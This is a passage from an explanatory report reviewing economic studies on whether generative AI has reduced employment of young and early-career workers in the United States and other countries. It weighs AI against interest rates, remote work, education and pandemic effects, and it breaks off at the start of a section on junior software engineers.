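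Meng and Chen followed the same kind of records to the end of 2025 in 21 states. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by about 13% in the most exposed fifth of industries and grew by about 9% in the rest. Putting those figures into the payroll study's formula gives a shortfall of about 20%, very close to 19%. Employment of 35- to 44-year-olds also fell slightly behind in exposed industries, and subtracting that smaller gap leaves about 16%. But similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008, so the pattern alone isn't evidence that AI caused the decline.

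These records make it unlikely that the decline is limited to ADP's clients. But they identify a worker's industry, not occupation, so a young cleaner on a software company's payroll counts as working in an exposed industry. The household surveys record occupations but have too few young respondents, so the payroll study can't be checked exactly against any public source.

### Has unemployment among young people risen too?

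If firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, more of them might be unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey. They counted an occupation as more exposed if people already use Claude for many of its tasks at work, and gave extra weight to uses that automate tasks. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose occupations had no significant recorded Claude use.

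The difference in unemployment between these groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method would detect a rise of about one percentage point in this difference. It would therefore have detected a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, a white-collar equivalent of the Great Recession, but it could miss a modest effect on a small group.

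Unemployment was also flat among young workers in exposed occupations, but this is a poor test of whether graduates can get their first job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation and people who have never worked don't have one. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which these people started exposed jobs averaged 14% below its 2022 level, while the rate for unexposed jobs stayed at about 2% a month. The drop is only just statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such drop among people over 25.

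*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, by Fairlie and Wu (2026), avoids the problem of missing occupations by looking at all recent graduates together. It covers people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compares June to August 2026 with the previous four summers. Unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher in those months, when new graduates start looking for work.

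Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse that summer but weaker evidence against a slow deterioration, because the earlier summers came after ChatGPT's release or shortly before it.

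Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In May 2026, *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, 2026) compared the 5.6% with an overall unemployment rate of 4.2% and noted that the two rates had been nearly identical four years earlier.

*College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that graduate unemployment was 5.2% between July and September 2026, the lowest for over a year. The New York Fed had reported a rate of about 5.7% at the end of 2025. This fall is consistent with the widening gap in the payroll records, because a graduate who fails to get an analyst's job and works in a shop instead counts as employed.

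The New York Fed calls graduates underemployed if they work in jobs that don't usually require a degree. In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% were underemployed, the same share as at the end of 2025, when it was the highest since 2020. The share has only edged up over the past three years, according to *Class of 2026* (2026) by EPI, a Washington think tank. It should be climbing quickly if AI were pushing large numbers of graduates out of exposed work. EPI also found job growth in the occupations that young graduates tend to enter. Some graduates have always started in jobs that don't require a degree and moved on once they had experience, so it will take several more years to see whether those who are underemployed now do the same.

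## Is AI the cause of the gap between young and experienced workers?

When ChatGPT came out, US interest rates were rising fast, firms that had recruited heavily during the pandemic were cutting back, many offices had gone remote, and new graduates had spent part of their education in lockdown. Any of these could have reduced junior hiring in office jobs that are also highly exposed to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson attributes only part of the gap in his payroll data to AI. "AI is not the whole story, but it's part of the story," he said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

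Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for them. Using firms with payroll records going back to January 2018, they compared growth in young people's employment in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Adjusting for remote work, for example, means comparing occupations where it is about equally common. If remote work were the cause, this adjustment should remove most of the gap.

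| Adjusted for | Gap for ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Education | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, while adjusting for education halves it. After all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant. But the margin of error still includes a gap as large as the original, so this isn't evidence that AI had no effect. The results also depend on how well each measure captures what it is meant to represent.

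### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that rising interest rates explain the fall in junior employment better than AI does. Both work for Google, which sells AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. They analysed 238 million US job advertisements and found that advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year.

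They also think the fall in employment came too early for AI to have caused it. Almost half of the decline that the payroll study first reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with data protection for companies, wasn't released until that August. Few firms could have redesigned their work around a new and unreliable chatbot in six months.

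Higher interest rates could hit the jobs most exposed to AI hardest because of the industries they are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell further than those for other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

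In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied with other economists' estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. On average, the occupations most exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. This is why adjusting for sensitivity to rates makes so little difference.

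However, those estimates come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. They could easily miss how rising interest rates in 2022 affected graduate recruitment at software companies. Meng and Chen tried their own measure, but it worked too poorly to rule out interest rates.

The later data fit the interest-rate explanation less well, because the gap kept widening until June 2026 even though rates stabilised and then fell. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they now attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes. Interest rates may therefore explain a good deal of what happened in 2022 and 2023, and much less of what has happened since.

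### What a hiring freeze does to the youngest age group

A general hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group most, whatever caused the freeze. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, which hires and dismisses nobody for a year. If there are 100 people of each age, the group aged 22 to 25 starts with 400. A year later, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have joined, so 300 are left. The group aged 26 to 30 still has 500, because it loses its 30-year-olds but gains the former 25-year-olds. Employment in the youngest group falls by 25%, even though the freeze applied equally to every age.

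The freeze could have produced the payroll gap only if it was deeper in exposed occupations, and the job advertisements suggest that it was. Within those occupations, advertisements for junior posts fell no more than those for senior posts and stabilised sooner, which counts against the idea that AI mainly replaces juniors. But advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, particularly now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling.

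A hiring freeze could also affect young people more in jobs exposed to AI, because more of those jobs require a degree and so more people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where the age of entry should matter less.

Meng and Chen show how the recent decline differs from those after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. In their figures, they sort industries by present AI exposure and cover the same 21 states throughout.

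| Change in employment | 2001 recession and after | 2008–09 recession and after | Recent period, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline of young workers in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |

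The relative decline was about as large each time, but the recent one happened while total employment was growing, and older workers in exposed industries haven't lost jobs as they did in the earlier one. Meng and Chen also looked at 30 three-year periods outside the 2007–09 recession. In nearly all of them, young workers in exposed industries ended up between 8% behind and 9% ahead by the same measure.

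The gap may still reflect differences between broad sectors more than AI exposure. When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure scores among industries within the same sector, about 12% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Something that held back young people throughout finance, for example, could look like an effect of AI.

### Remote work

Most jobs that people can do from home are also fairly exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used this overlap to challenge the link between AI and junior hiring in *The Broken Ladder*. They estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work together, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Remote work still predicted a fall in early-career hiring, but the link with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable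 from zero.

Remote work could plausibly explain the gap because beginners need more supervision than experienced staff, as The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) points out. A senior engineer who would have noticed a new colleague struggling at the next desk may not notice it from home. If beginners take longer to become useful, firms have less reason to hire them.

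Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and copied their method as closely as possible, but got the opposite result from payroll data. The table shows the change since 2019 in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure, estimated alone | −0.48 | −1.06 |
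| Remote work, estimated alone | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| AI exposure, adjusted for remote work | −0.64 | −1.52 |
| Remote work, adjusted for AI exposure | +0.20 | +0.59 |

The disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, with a classification of each role's seniority. The payroll study used age instead. Neither approach is obviously better, since profiles leave out many workers and a 24-year-old isn't always in a junior role.

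The payroll estimates also varied before generative AI existed. The estimate for AI exposure alone was −0.43 in 2018, almost the same as in 2022, so only the later decline is unusual.

Among on-site jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, employment of young people also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, so remote work can't easily explain the slower growth.

Remote work and AI may both contribute to the gap, and they may reinforce each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. A manager who already sends a junior analyst written instructions and gets a file back could send the same instructions to an AI system.

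### How much of the fall only undid the pandemic boom?

Young people in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff were more likely than waiters or shop assistants to keep their jobs. By mid-2020, their employment relative to young people in the least exposed jobs had risen about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points.

The first 13 points of that fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and only undid the boom, leaving young people in exposed jobs roughly where they had been before the pandemic. The other 17 points took them below that level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, but the decline went on for more than three years.

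The speed of the decline is weaker evidence that AI is the cause. The decline was 13 points between mid-2020 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or a little over 5 points a year, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or a little under 5 points a year. It did not speed up after the release. Frank and co-authors also found that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release, in a 2026 paper that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. AI may have taken over as the cause just as the pandemic effect ran out, or a single slow change, such as weaker demand for graduates, may have driven the decline throughout.

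Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic. A firm that recruited too many 23-year-olds in 2021 had plenty of 26-year-olds in 2024, so it needed fewer beginners for a while. This could push junior employment below its old level, as in Friebel's model, where firms alternate between having too many and too few seniors. But the gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

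The same test counts against a change in US tax rules as the explanation. From 2022, firms could no longer immediately deduct the cost of research and development, including software development, from their taxable income. This made programmers more expensive in the short run and may well have reduced junior hiring in software, but it can hardly explain why firms in other industries hired fewer young people for other kinds of work exposed to AI.

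### Why education is so hard to separate from AI

Recent graduates may be less well prepared than earlier ones because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. Jobs exposed to AI employ more graduates, so if employers were disappointed with new graduates and hired fewer of them, young people's employment would fall mainly in those jobs, even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates, which cut the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In their larger sample, which begins in 2021, the same adjustment cut it from 19.3 to 5.9 points. If graduate jobs have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figures are better estimates of AI's effect.

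But AI may mainly replace the codified knowledge that graduates bring. If so, adjusting for education would remove much of the effect the economists want to measure, just as adjusting for lung damage would hide many of the deaths from smoking. The larger figures, which don't adjust for education, would then be better.

The data can't establish whether AI caused the gap because education and AI exposure are so closely correlated. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so adjusting for education leaves few similar occupations to compare. Among occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. That looks more like a problem with graduate jobs in general than an effect of AI.

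Two other results suggest that weaker schooling isn't the full explanation. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. When Meng and Chen repeated their household-survey comparison with college graduates only, the relative decline of young workers was about as large as for everyone, but the sample was small and the result could be due to chance.

### Comparing jobs within the same firm

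Many of the rival explanations affect some firms more than others, so estimates that adjust for firm-wide changes help test them.

Using this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell by about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. It fell by 11% in the next fifth, although we would expect a larger effect where exposure is highest. When they kept only firms that hired enough young people, as in the original version of the study, the fall in the most exposed fifth was 5% and no longer statistically significant. The evidence within firms therefore points in the same direction as the simple comparison but is much weaker.

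### Firms that hired people to introduce AI

None of these tests shows whether an employer uses AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger instead compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they use LinkedIn profiles to follow 65 million workers at about 281,000 US firms from 2015 to early 2025.

To find firms that had adopted generative AI, they searched almost 199 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and about 603,000 contained at least one. A language model then picked out the 131,845 advertisements for someone to introduce or run generative AI in the firm's own work. Any firm with at least one such advertisement counted as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters made up under 4% of the firms in the sample but had 16% of the jobs. After 2022, mentions of AI in employees' own profiles rose much faster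 at these firms than at others, which supports the method.

Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015 and continued to. The decline in junior employment was concentrated in occupations with high AI exposure.

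The decline came from reduced hiring. After 2022, adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter, relative to other firms, while about one fewer junior left per quarter. Adopters are much larger than the average firm and hire about 15 juniors per quarter, so the fall in hiring is closer to 25% than to the 80% that Hosseini and Lichtinger report. Their figure compares the drop with the average for all firms, which is about five hires per quarter.

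Junior employment at the adopters began to fall in early 2023, before most of them had advertised for anyone to introduce AI. They may have cut junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do soon, or for another reason.

Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore lined up the firms by the date each first advertised for an AI specialist. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, began to fall about six months after it, and was 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence that AI is the cause, because a shock that hit every firm in early 2023 wouldn't produce declines timed to each firm's first advertisement. The date only approximates when a firm started using AI, since it may do so long before it advertises for a specialist.

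### How adopters differ from other firms

Firms that adopt AI were different from other firms to begin with, and the differences could also affect whom they hire.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors as a share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Juniors in highly exposed jobs | 47% | 22% |
| Firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |
| Firms in professional services | 28% | 15% |

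Suppose investors told a software company in 2023 to cut costs. It might have cancelled its graduate programme and, in the same month, advertised for someone to introduce AI. Junior hiring would fall after the company adopted AI, but pressure from investors would have caused both the fall and the adoption.

Hosseini and Lichtinger adjusted for trends among juniors and seniors in each industry, and the result held. They also found no sign that adopters had reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021. These checks are useful, but the industry groups are so broad that they put software companies with newspapers. How firms reacted to the earlier rate changes may also be a poor guide to how they reacted to the steepest series of increases in 40 years.

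Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm doesn't remove the problem either, because a firm that needs to save money usually stops hiring graduates before it dismisses experienced staff. Comparing juniors in exposed jobs with other juniors at the same firm is more informative, since a cancelled graduate programme should affect both groups. At firms that adopted AI, employment of juniors in exposed jobs fell by about 7% relative to other juniors after ChatGPT's release. But it had grown by about twice as much between 2018 and 2022, so some of the fall may have reversed that growth.

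The estimate could also be too low or too high for other reasons. Many employees use ChatGPT at firms that have never advertised for an AI specialist. If this reduces junior hiring at those firms too, the comparison group shows some of the same effect, and the estimate is too low. But beginners whom adopters turn away may find jobs at other firms. That would widen the difference between the two groups by more than it reduces the total number of junior jobs, so the estimate would overstate the total loss.

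Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison because ADP had removed the firms' names. Instead, they grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states with the most use, and fell least in the states with the least use. This is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but the states with the most use may also have more technology firms and more remote work.

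### What kind of study would settle the question?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent data on every American worker, including age and occupation. With that data, researchers could see where young people found other work, but not why a particular firm didn't hire them.

To tell whether AI caused the gap, economists need to know what each employer did and when. Meng and Chen call for records of when employers hire, replace people who leave, and dismiss staff, linked to AI use measured before those decisions. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* also calls for detailed data on AI adoption, so that researchers can separate its effects from those of remote work.

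Even then, firms would choose whether to adopt AI. Randomizing when each firm gets AI would solve this problem without permanently denying it to any firm. For example, a company that sells accounting software to thousands of firms could switch on a new AI feature for its clients in random order over two years. Researchers could then track whom each client hired, for which tasks, and how often staff worked from home. If junior hiring fell only after the feature arrived, and only for work the feature can do, neither interest rates nor weaker schooling could explain the result.

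Such a study could still miss part of AI's effect. Clients waiting for the feature would know it was coming, and some might stop hiring beginners before it arrived.

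## Does the same pattern appear in other countries?

Danish and Swedish employers report each month whom they pay, and researchers can link those reports to every worker's age and occupation, which gives them much of the data that American economists want. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, combined the Danish records with a survey of 25,000 workers that shows which employers encourage staff to use AI chatbots. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, had no such survey for Sweden and relied on AI exposure scores.

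Lodefalk and colleagues also review other research, including Klein Teeselink's 2025 study of the United Kingdom and Kauhanen and Rouvinen's 2026 study of Finland. Rost and Stephany describe a 2026 German study by Arntz and co-authors. Meng and Chen describe a French study by Palladino and co-authors, and Yu and Moon describe the evidence from South Korea.

| Country | Data | Measure of AI | Group | Result |
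|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Employment records linked to a survey, to December 2024 | Whether employers encourage chatbots and workers use them | Early-career workers; all ages | No effect on early-career jobs; no effect above 2% on users' earnings or hours |
| Sweden | Payroll reports for the whole workforce, to early 2025 | Exposure | Ages 22–25 | Down 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer |
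| Finland | Income register for the whole population | Exposure | Young workers | No decline |
| Germany | Employment, adjusted for remote work and recession | Exposure | Ages 20–29 | Negative, but not statistically significant |
| France | Starts and ends of permanent contracts | Exposure | Young workers | Fewer of both in highly exposed jobs |
| United Kingdom | Job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles | Exposure | Junior roles | Down 5.8% |
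| South Korea | IT job advertisements, 2023 to 2024 | None | Entry-level posts | All IT advertisements down 43%; 4.4% were entry-level |

None of these figures can be compared directly with the 19% shortfall in American payrolls. The Swedish estimate compares jobs at the same employer, so the closest American equivalent is the fall of about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. The British figure is similar in size but counts junior roles rather than young people.

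### Do the Danish results rule out an effect as large as the American one?

In Denmark too, early-career employment has fallen in AI-exposed occupations such as software development, customer support, law and marketing. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the early-career share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces with the same kinds of jobs.

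Their margin of error excludes an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even if all of them had seen the largest fall the data allow, this would explain:

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the national decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at American firms that adopted AI fell about 9% relative to other firms. A 9% fall from a share of 8% is about 0.7 points. The Danish data rule out an effect of that size from encouraging chatbot use, because it is twice the largest fall consistent with them.

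AI could still have reduced junior hiring in ways that the Danish comparison doesn't rule out. The American adopters had advertised for someone to introduce AI into the firm's work, a bigger step than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. In Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had still used them at work, so the comparison group included many AI users. Employers in both groups might also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to improve. The Danish data end in December 2024, when the American decline within firms had only recently become statistically significant.

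The results for earnings and hours are also precise, but they are less informative about beginners. Chatbot users did no better or worse on either measure than similar non-users, and this was true even of those who reported saving over an hour a day. But Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who had jobs in exposed occupations in 2024, so their sample couldn't include anyone who never got such a job.

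Firms seem to have changed workers' tasks to absorb the time that chatbots saved. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent that time on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% where employers didn't. Some of the new work involved checking AI's output or writing rules for its use.

Chatbots may also have helped some people enter a new field. Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, and users who did so saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes. The link was strongest in IT support and absent in teaching and accountancy, which require years of prior education. People who have just changed occupation may find chatbots more useful, so this doesn't establish that chatbots helped them make the change.

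### Are Swedish employers hiring fewer beginners?

In Sweden, the relative decline among workers aged 22 to 25 began in the first half of 2024, when it was 2.9%, and reached 5.5% a year later. It reached 4.9% among those aged 26 to 30, so the effect extends further up the age range than in the United States. The decline was 1.3% for those aged 31 to 34 and under 1% for those aged 35 to 49. Workers over 50 gained 1.3%, but their employment in exposed jobs was already rising before ChatGPT.

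The decline for the youngest group averages only 1% over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. The estimates had moved by more than that before the release, so the case for an AI effect depends almost entirely on what happened from 2024 onward.

In an article for ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report that most of this decline came from reduced hiring, while the change in separations was about a quarter as large. They also found that the average decline was larger for young women (1.6%) than for young men (0.7%). About two-fifths of the difference arises because women more often work in exposed jobs such as payroll administration.

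A gap in the occupation records gives some reason to doubt the size of the decline. Lodefalk and colleagues take occupations from an annual register that ends in 2023, the year before the decline begins. A student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 may still count as a shop assistant. Someone who started their first job in 2024 may have no recorded occupation, and the analysis leaves out anyone without one. The share of workers with no recorded occupation rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

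Suppose a software company has 100 programmers aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and the company hires 25 graduates to replace them. If the records miss the graduates' new occupation, they show only 75 young programmers after a year. The error would look like a fall in hiring, with no rise in departures.

Lodefalk and colleagues argue that outdated occupation data would make the measured decline too small, but in this example such data create a decline. The researchers also found no sign that missing occupation data had become more common in exposed jobs than in others, although this is hard to check when the occupation is the missing information. In their unadjusted counts, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 44% in the most exposed quarter of occupations and by 11% in the rest. This gap is much larger than the American one, which suggests that the records are missing some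 recruits. Repeating the analysis with occupation data for 2024 and 2025 would show how much of the decline is real.

### Less conclusive evidence from Germany, France and South Korea

Arntz and co-authors consider recession the main reason for weaker employment among young Germans. After they account for recession and remote work, the remaining link with AI is negative but not statistically significant, according to Rost and Stephany. That alone doesn't rule out a large effect. For example, an estimate of −6% with a margin of error of 10 points either way would not be statistically significant either, but it would be consistent with a fall of 16%.

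The German age group could hide an effect too. If employment fell by 10% among people aged 22 to 25 and not at all among others in their twenties, the fall for the whole group would be about 4%. Lodefalk and colleagues also cite a German study by Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt in which experts gained from AI exposure and non-experts lost. That result is closer to the expected pattern, but it isn't a direct test of age.

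Hellwagner and Weber (2026) found in *Generation Z so häufig im Arbeitsmarkt wie junge Leute seit Jahrzehnten nicht* that young Germans' participation in the labour market had kept rising despite the economic crisis. Overall participation figures can't show whether the same pattern appears in Germany, however. Young people, especially students, are particularly likely to work in restaurants and shops, so participation can rise while graduate office jobs become scarcer.

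Other economies are weak too, not just Germany's. *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand* (Chaloupka and Dias Da Silva, 2026) describes worsening job prospects for young people across the euro area. Lambert and Schindler, whose data include Britain, Canada and Australia, attribute much of the apparent AI effect on junior hiring to remote work.

In France, Palladino and co-authors found that employers hired fewer young people into permanent jobs highly exposed to AI, and that fewer contracts ended. With fewer people leaving, employment falls by less than hiring does, but someone looking for a first job still finds fewer openings. In DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), French government economists also describe an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but conclude that it is too early to determine AI's total effect.

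South Korea's technology companies have largely stopped recruiting beginners in yearly cohorts, according to Yu and Moon. IT job advertisements fell by 43%, but without a comparison with work less exposed to AI, it is unclear how much AI contributed. The Bank of Korea nevertheless calls the shift seniority-biased technological change. It argues that Korean firms are slow to cut pay and tend to protect senior staff, so new entrants are hurt most.

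### Job advertisements in 110 economies

The broadest international comparison suggests that AI may affect the occupations exposed to it without affecting beginners more. Ando and co-authors studied online job advertisements in 110 economies and found that advertisements for more exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release. The fall was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones. Rost and Stephany list the OECD's 2026 analysis among studies that found either no distinct decline in junior hiring or no rise in unemployment since language models became common.

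Averaging over so many economies could hide an effect that occurs only where firms use AI heavily. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that over half the population used AI in some countries, but that probably under 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The lack of a significant difference between junior and senior posts also doesn't show that both fell equally.

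Advertisements don't show whom an employer hires, either. A company could run the same analyst advertisement as in 2021 but hire a 32-year-old instead of a 23-year-old. This might explain why employment records in Sweden show an age gap that advertisements don't. However, the advertisement studies have conflicting results. Liu, Wang and Yu found that entry-level advertisements in exposed American occupations had fallen by 18% by the third year after ChatGPT's release.

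Swedish job advertisements also help separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, because the central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk and colleagues examined 4.6 million advertisements. Those for the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise, and by a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, though the second fall could be due to chance. When the researchers used the American β score instead of the Swedish exposure measure, more of the decline came after ChatGPT's release, so the result depends on which jobs count as exposed.

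### Differences that researchers have tested

Sweden and Finland have similar records but opposite results. Kauhanen and Rouvinen compared jobs within the same Finnish firms, as the American payroll study did, and found no decline. If anything, young Finns in exposed jobs did slightly better. This is evidence against an effect as large as the American one, though its strength depends on the margin of error.

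Lodefalk and colleagues tested whether the two countries' different mixes of jobs explained the contrast. They reweighted the Swedish data to match Finland's industries and occupations and used the Finnish researchers' preferred exposure measure, but the Swedish decline hardly changed. However, if outdated occupation records account for part of that decline, the two countries may differ less than they appear to.

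Wage agreements could matter because they limit how far employers can lower pay. Suppose AI reduces the value of a beginner's work from €40,000 to €35,000 a year. An employer free to set pay might still hire at €34,000, but one bound by an agreed minimum of €38,000 would not.

Denmark allows a partial test of whether the way pay is set matters, since collective agreements set teachers' pay while software developers and marketing staff mostly negotiate their own. Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference between these groups in AI's effect on earnings or employment, but their estimates for individual occupations are imprecise. Flexible pay doesn't seem to have protected young Americans either, since firms cut hiring rather than starting pay.

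Unions might also protect existing staff at the expense of people trying to get hired. Meng and Chen compared parts of the American economy with above- and below-median union membership. The relative decline of young workers in exposed industries was about 20% in the more unionised part and 15% in the less unionised part. This is weak evidence for the idea, because median membership was only 4.9%, the two parts differ in many other ways, and Meng and Chen added the comparison after seeing their main results.

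### Explanations that remain suggestions

Sweden's last-in-first-out rule generally makes employers lay off their newest staff first. If a team of 20 has work for only 18, the two most recent hires lose their jobs, even if AI has affected everyone's work equally. Lodefalk and colleagues accept that the rule could account for part of the age gap. But layoffs under the rule would appear as separations, and most of the Swedish change was in hiring.

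The rule could still reduce hiring indirectly, by making firms that can't choose whom to dismiss more cautious about recruiting. But the pattern can occur without it, because the United States has no such general rule and its employment gap also came from reduced hiring. Hiring and firing are about as easy in Denmark as in the United States, yet Danish employers that encourage chatbot use haven't cut junior jobs.

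The results don't correlate closely with the speed of adoption either. Danish workers use AI about as much as Americans do. In South Korea, 51.8% of workers use it for work, almost double the American rate, according to the Bank of Korea. Two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees reported using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. Genre and Parpais found that these firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

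Such figures may be a poor measure of how much work AI does. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, found that many Germans use AI informally at work, with less training and smaller perceived productivity gains than formal users. A clerk who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user, but that use gives the employer little reason to cancel a graduate post. A better test would compare countries by how many tasks firms have handed over to AI.

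Vocational training may also help explain the differences between countries. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that it may lead young Finns into entry-level jobs that are less exposed to AI. Apprenticeships could also give beginners a more secure start, because the employer commits to training them for a fixed period. But employers may offer fewer apprenticeships if AI takes over the work apprentices do to pay for their training.

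Apprenticeships could therefore delay a decline instead of preventing it. A firm that takes on ten apprentices a year for three-year courses has 30 at a time. If it halves its intake, it has 25 after one year and 15 only after three. Employment figures for the first year would show a fall of a sixth, although the firm had already cut half its places for new applicants.

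## What has happened to junior software engineers?

American software companies mostly hire graduates straight into permanent jobs, so a smaller intake reduces the number of junior engineers without the delay a three-year apprenticeship would cause. These companies also adopted generative AI early. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, treat software engineering as a test case because AI's capabilities are most advanced there. If AI displaces beginners first in any profession, the evidence should be clearest in software engineering.

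### One feature from request to release

Suppose an online shop's customers want to change the delivery address after ordering. A product manager and a senior engineer agree what to allow, and the senior engineer splits the work into tickets, each a short description of one job. Juniors usually get the tickets that someone else has specified closely, such as adding a field to a form, writing tests or fixing a small bug. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) describes juniors' work as narrower, more routine and easier to review. Seniors spend more of their time designing the whole system, reviewing and coordinating.

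Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, describe the checks that new code usually goes through at large companies before customers see it: other engineers review the change, automated tests show whether it works with the existing system, a scanner looks for security weaknesses, and someone approves the release. The table follows the address feature through a typical team, though some teams leave more to AI and others less.

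| Step | Who traditionally does it | What a coding agent can do | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
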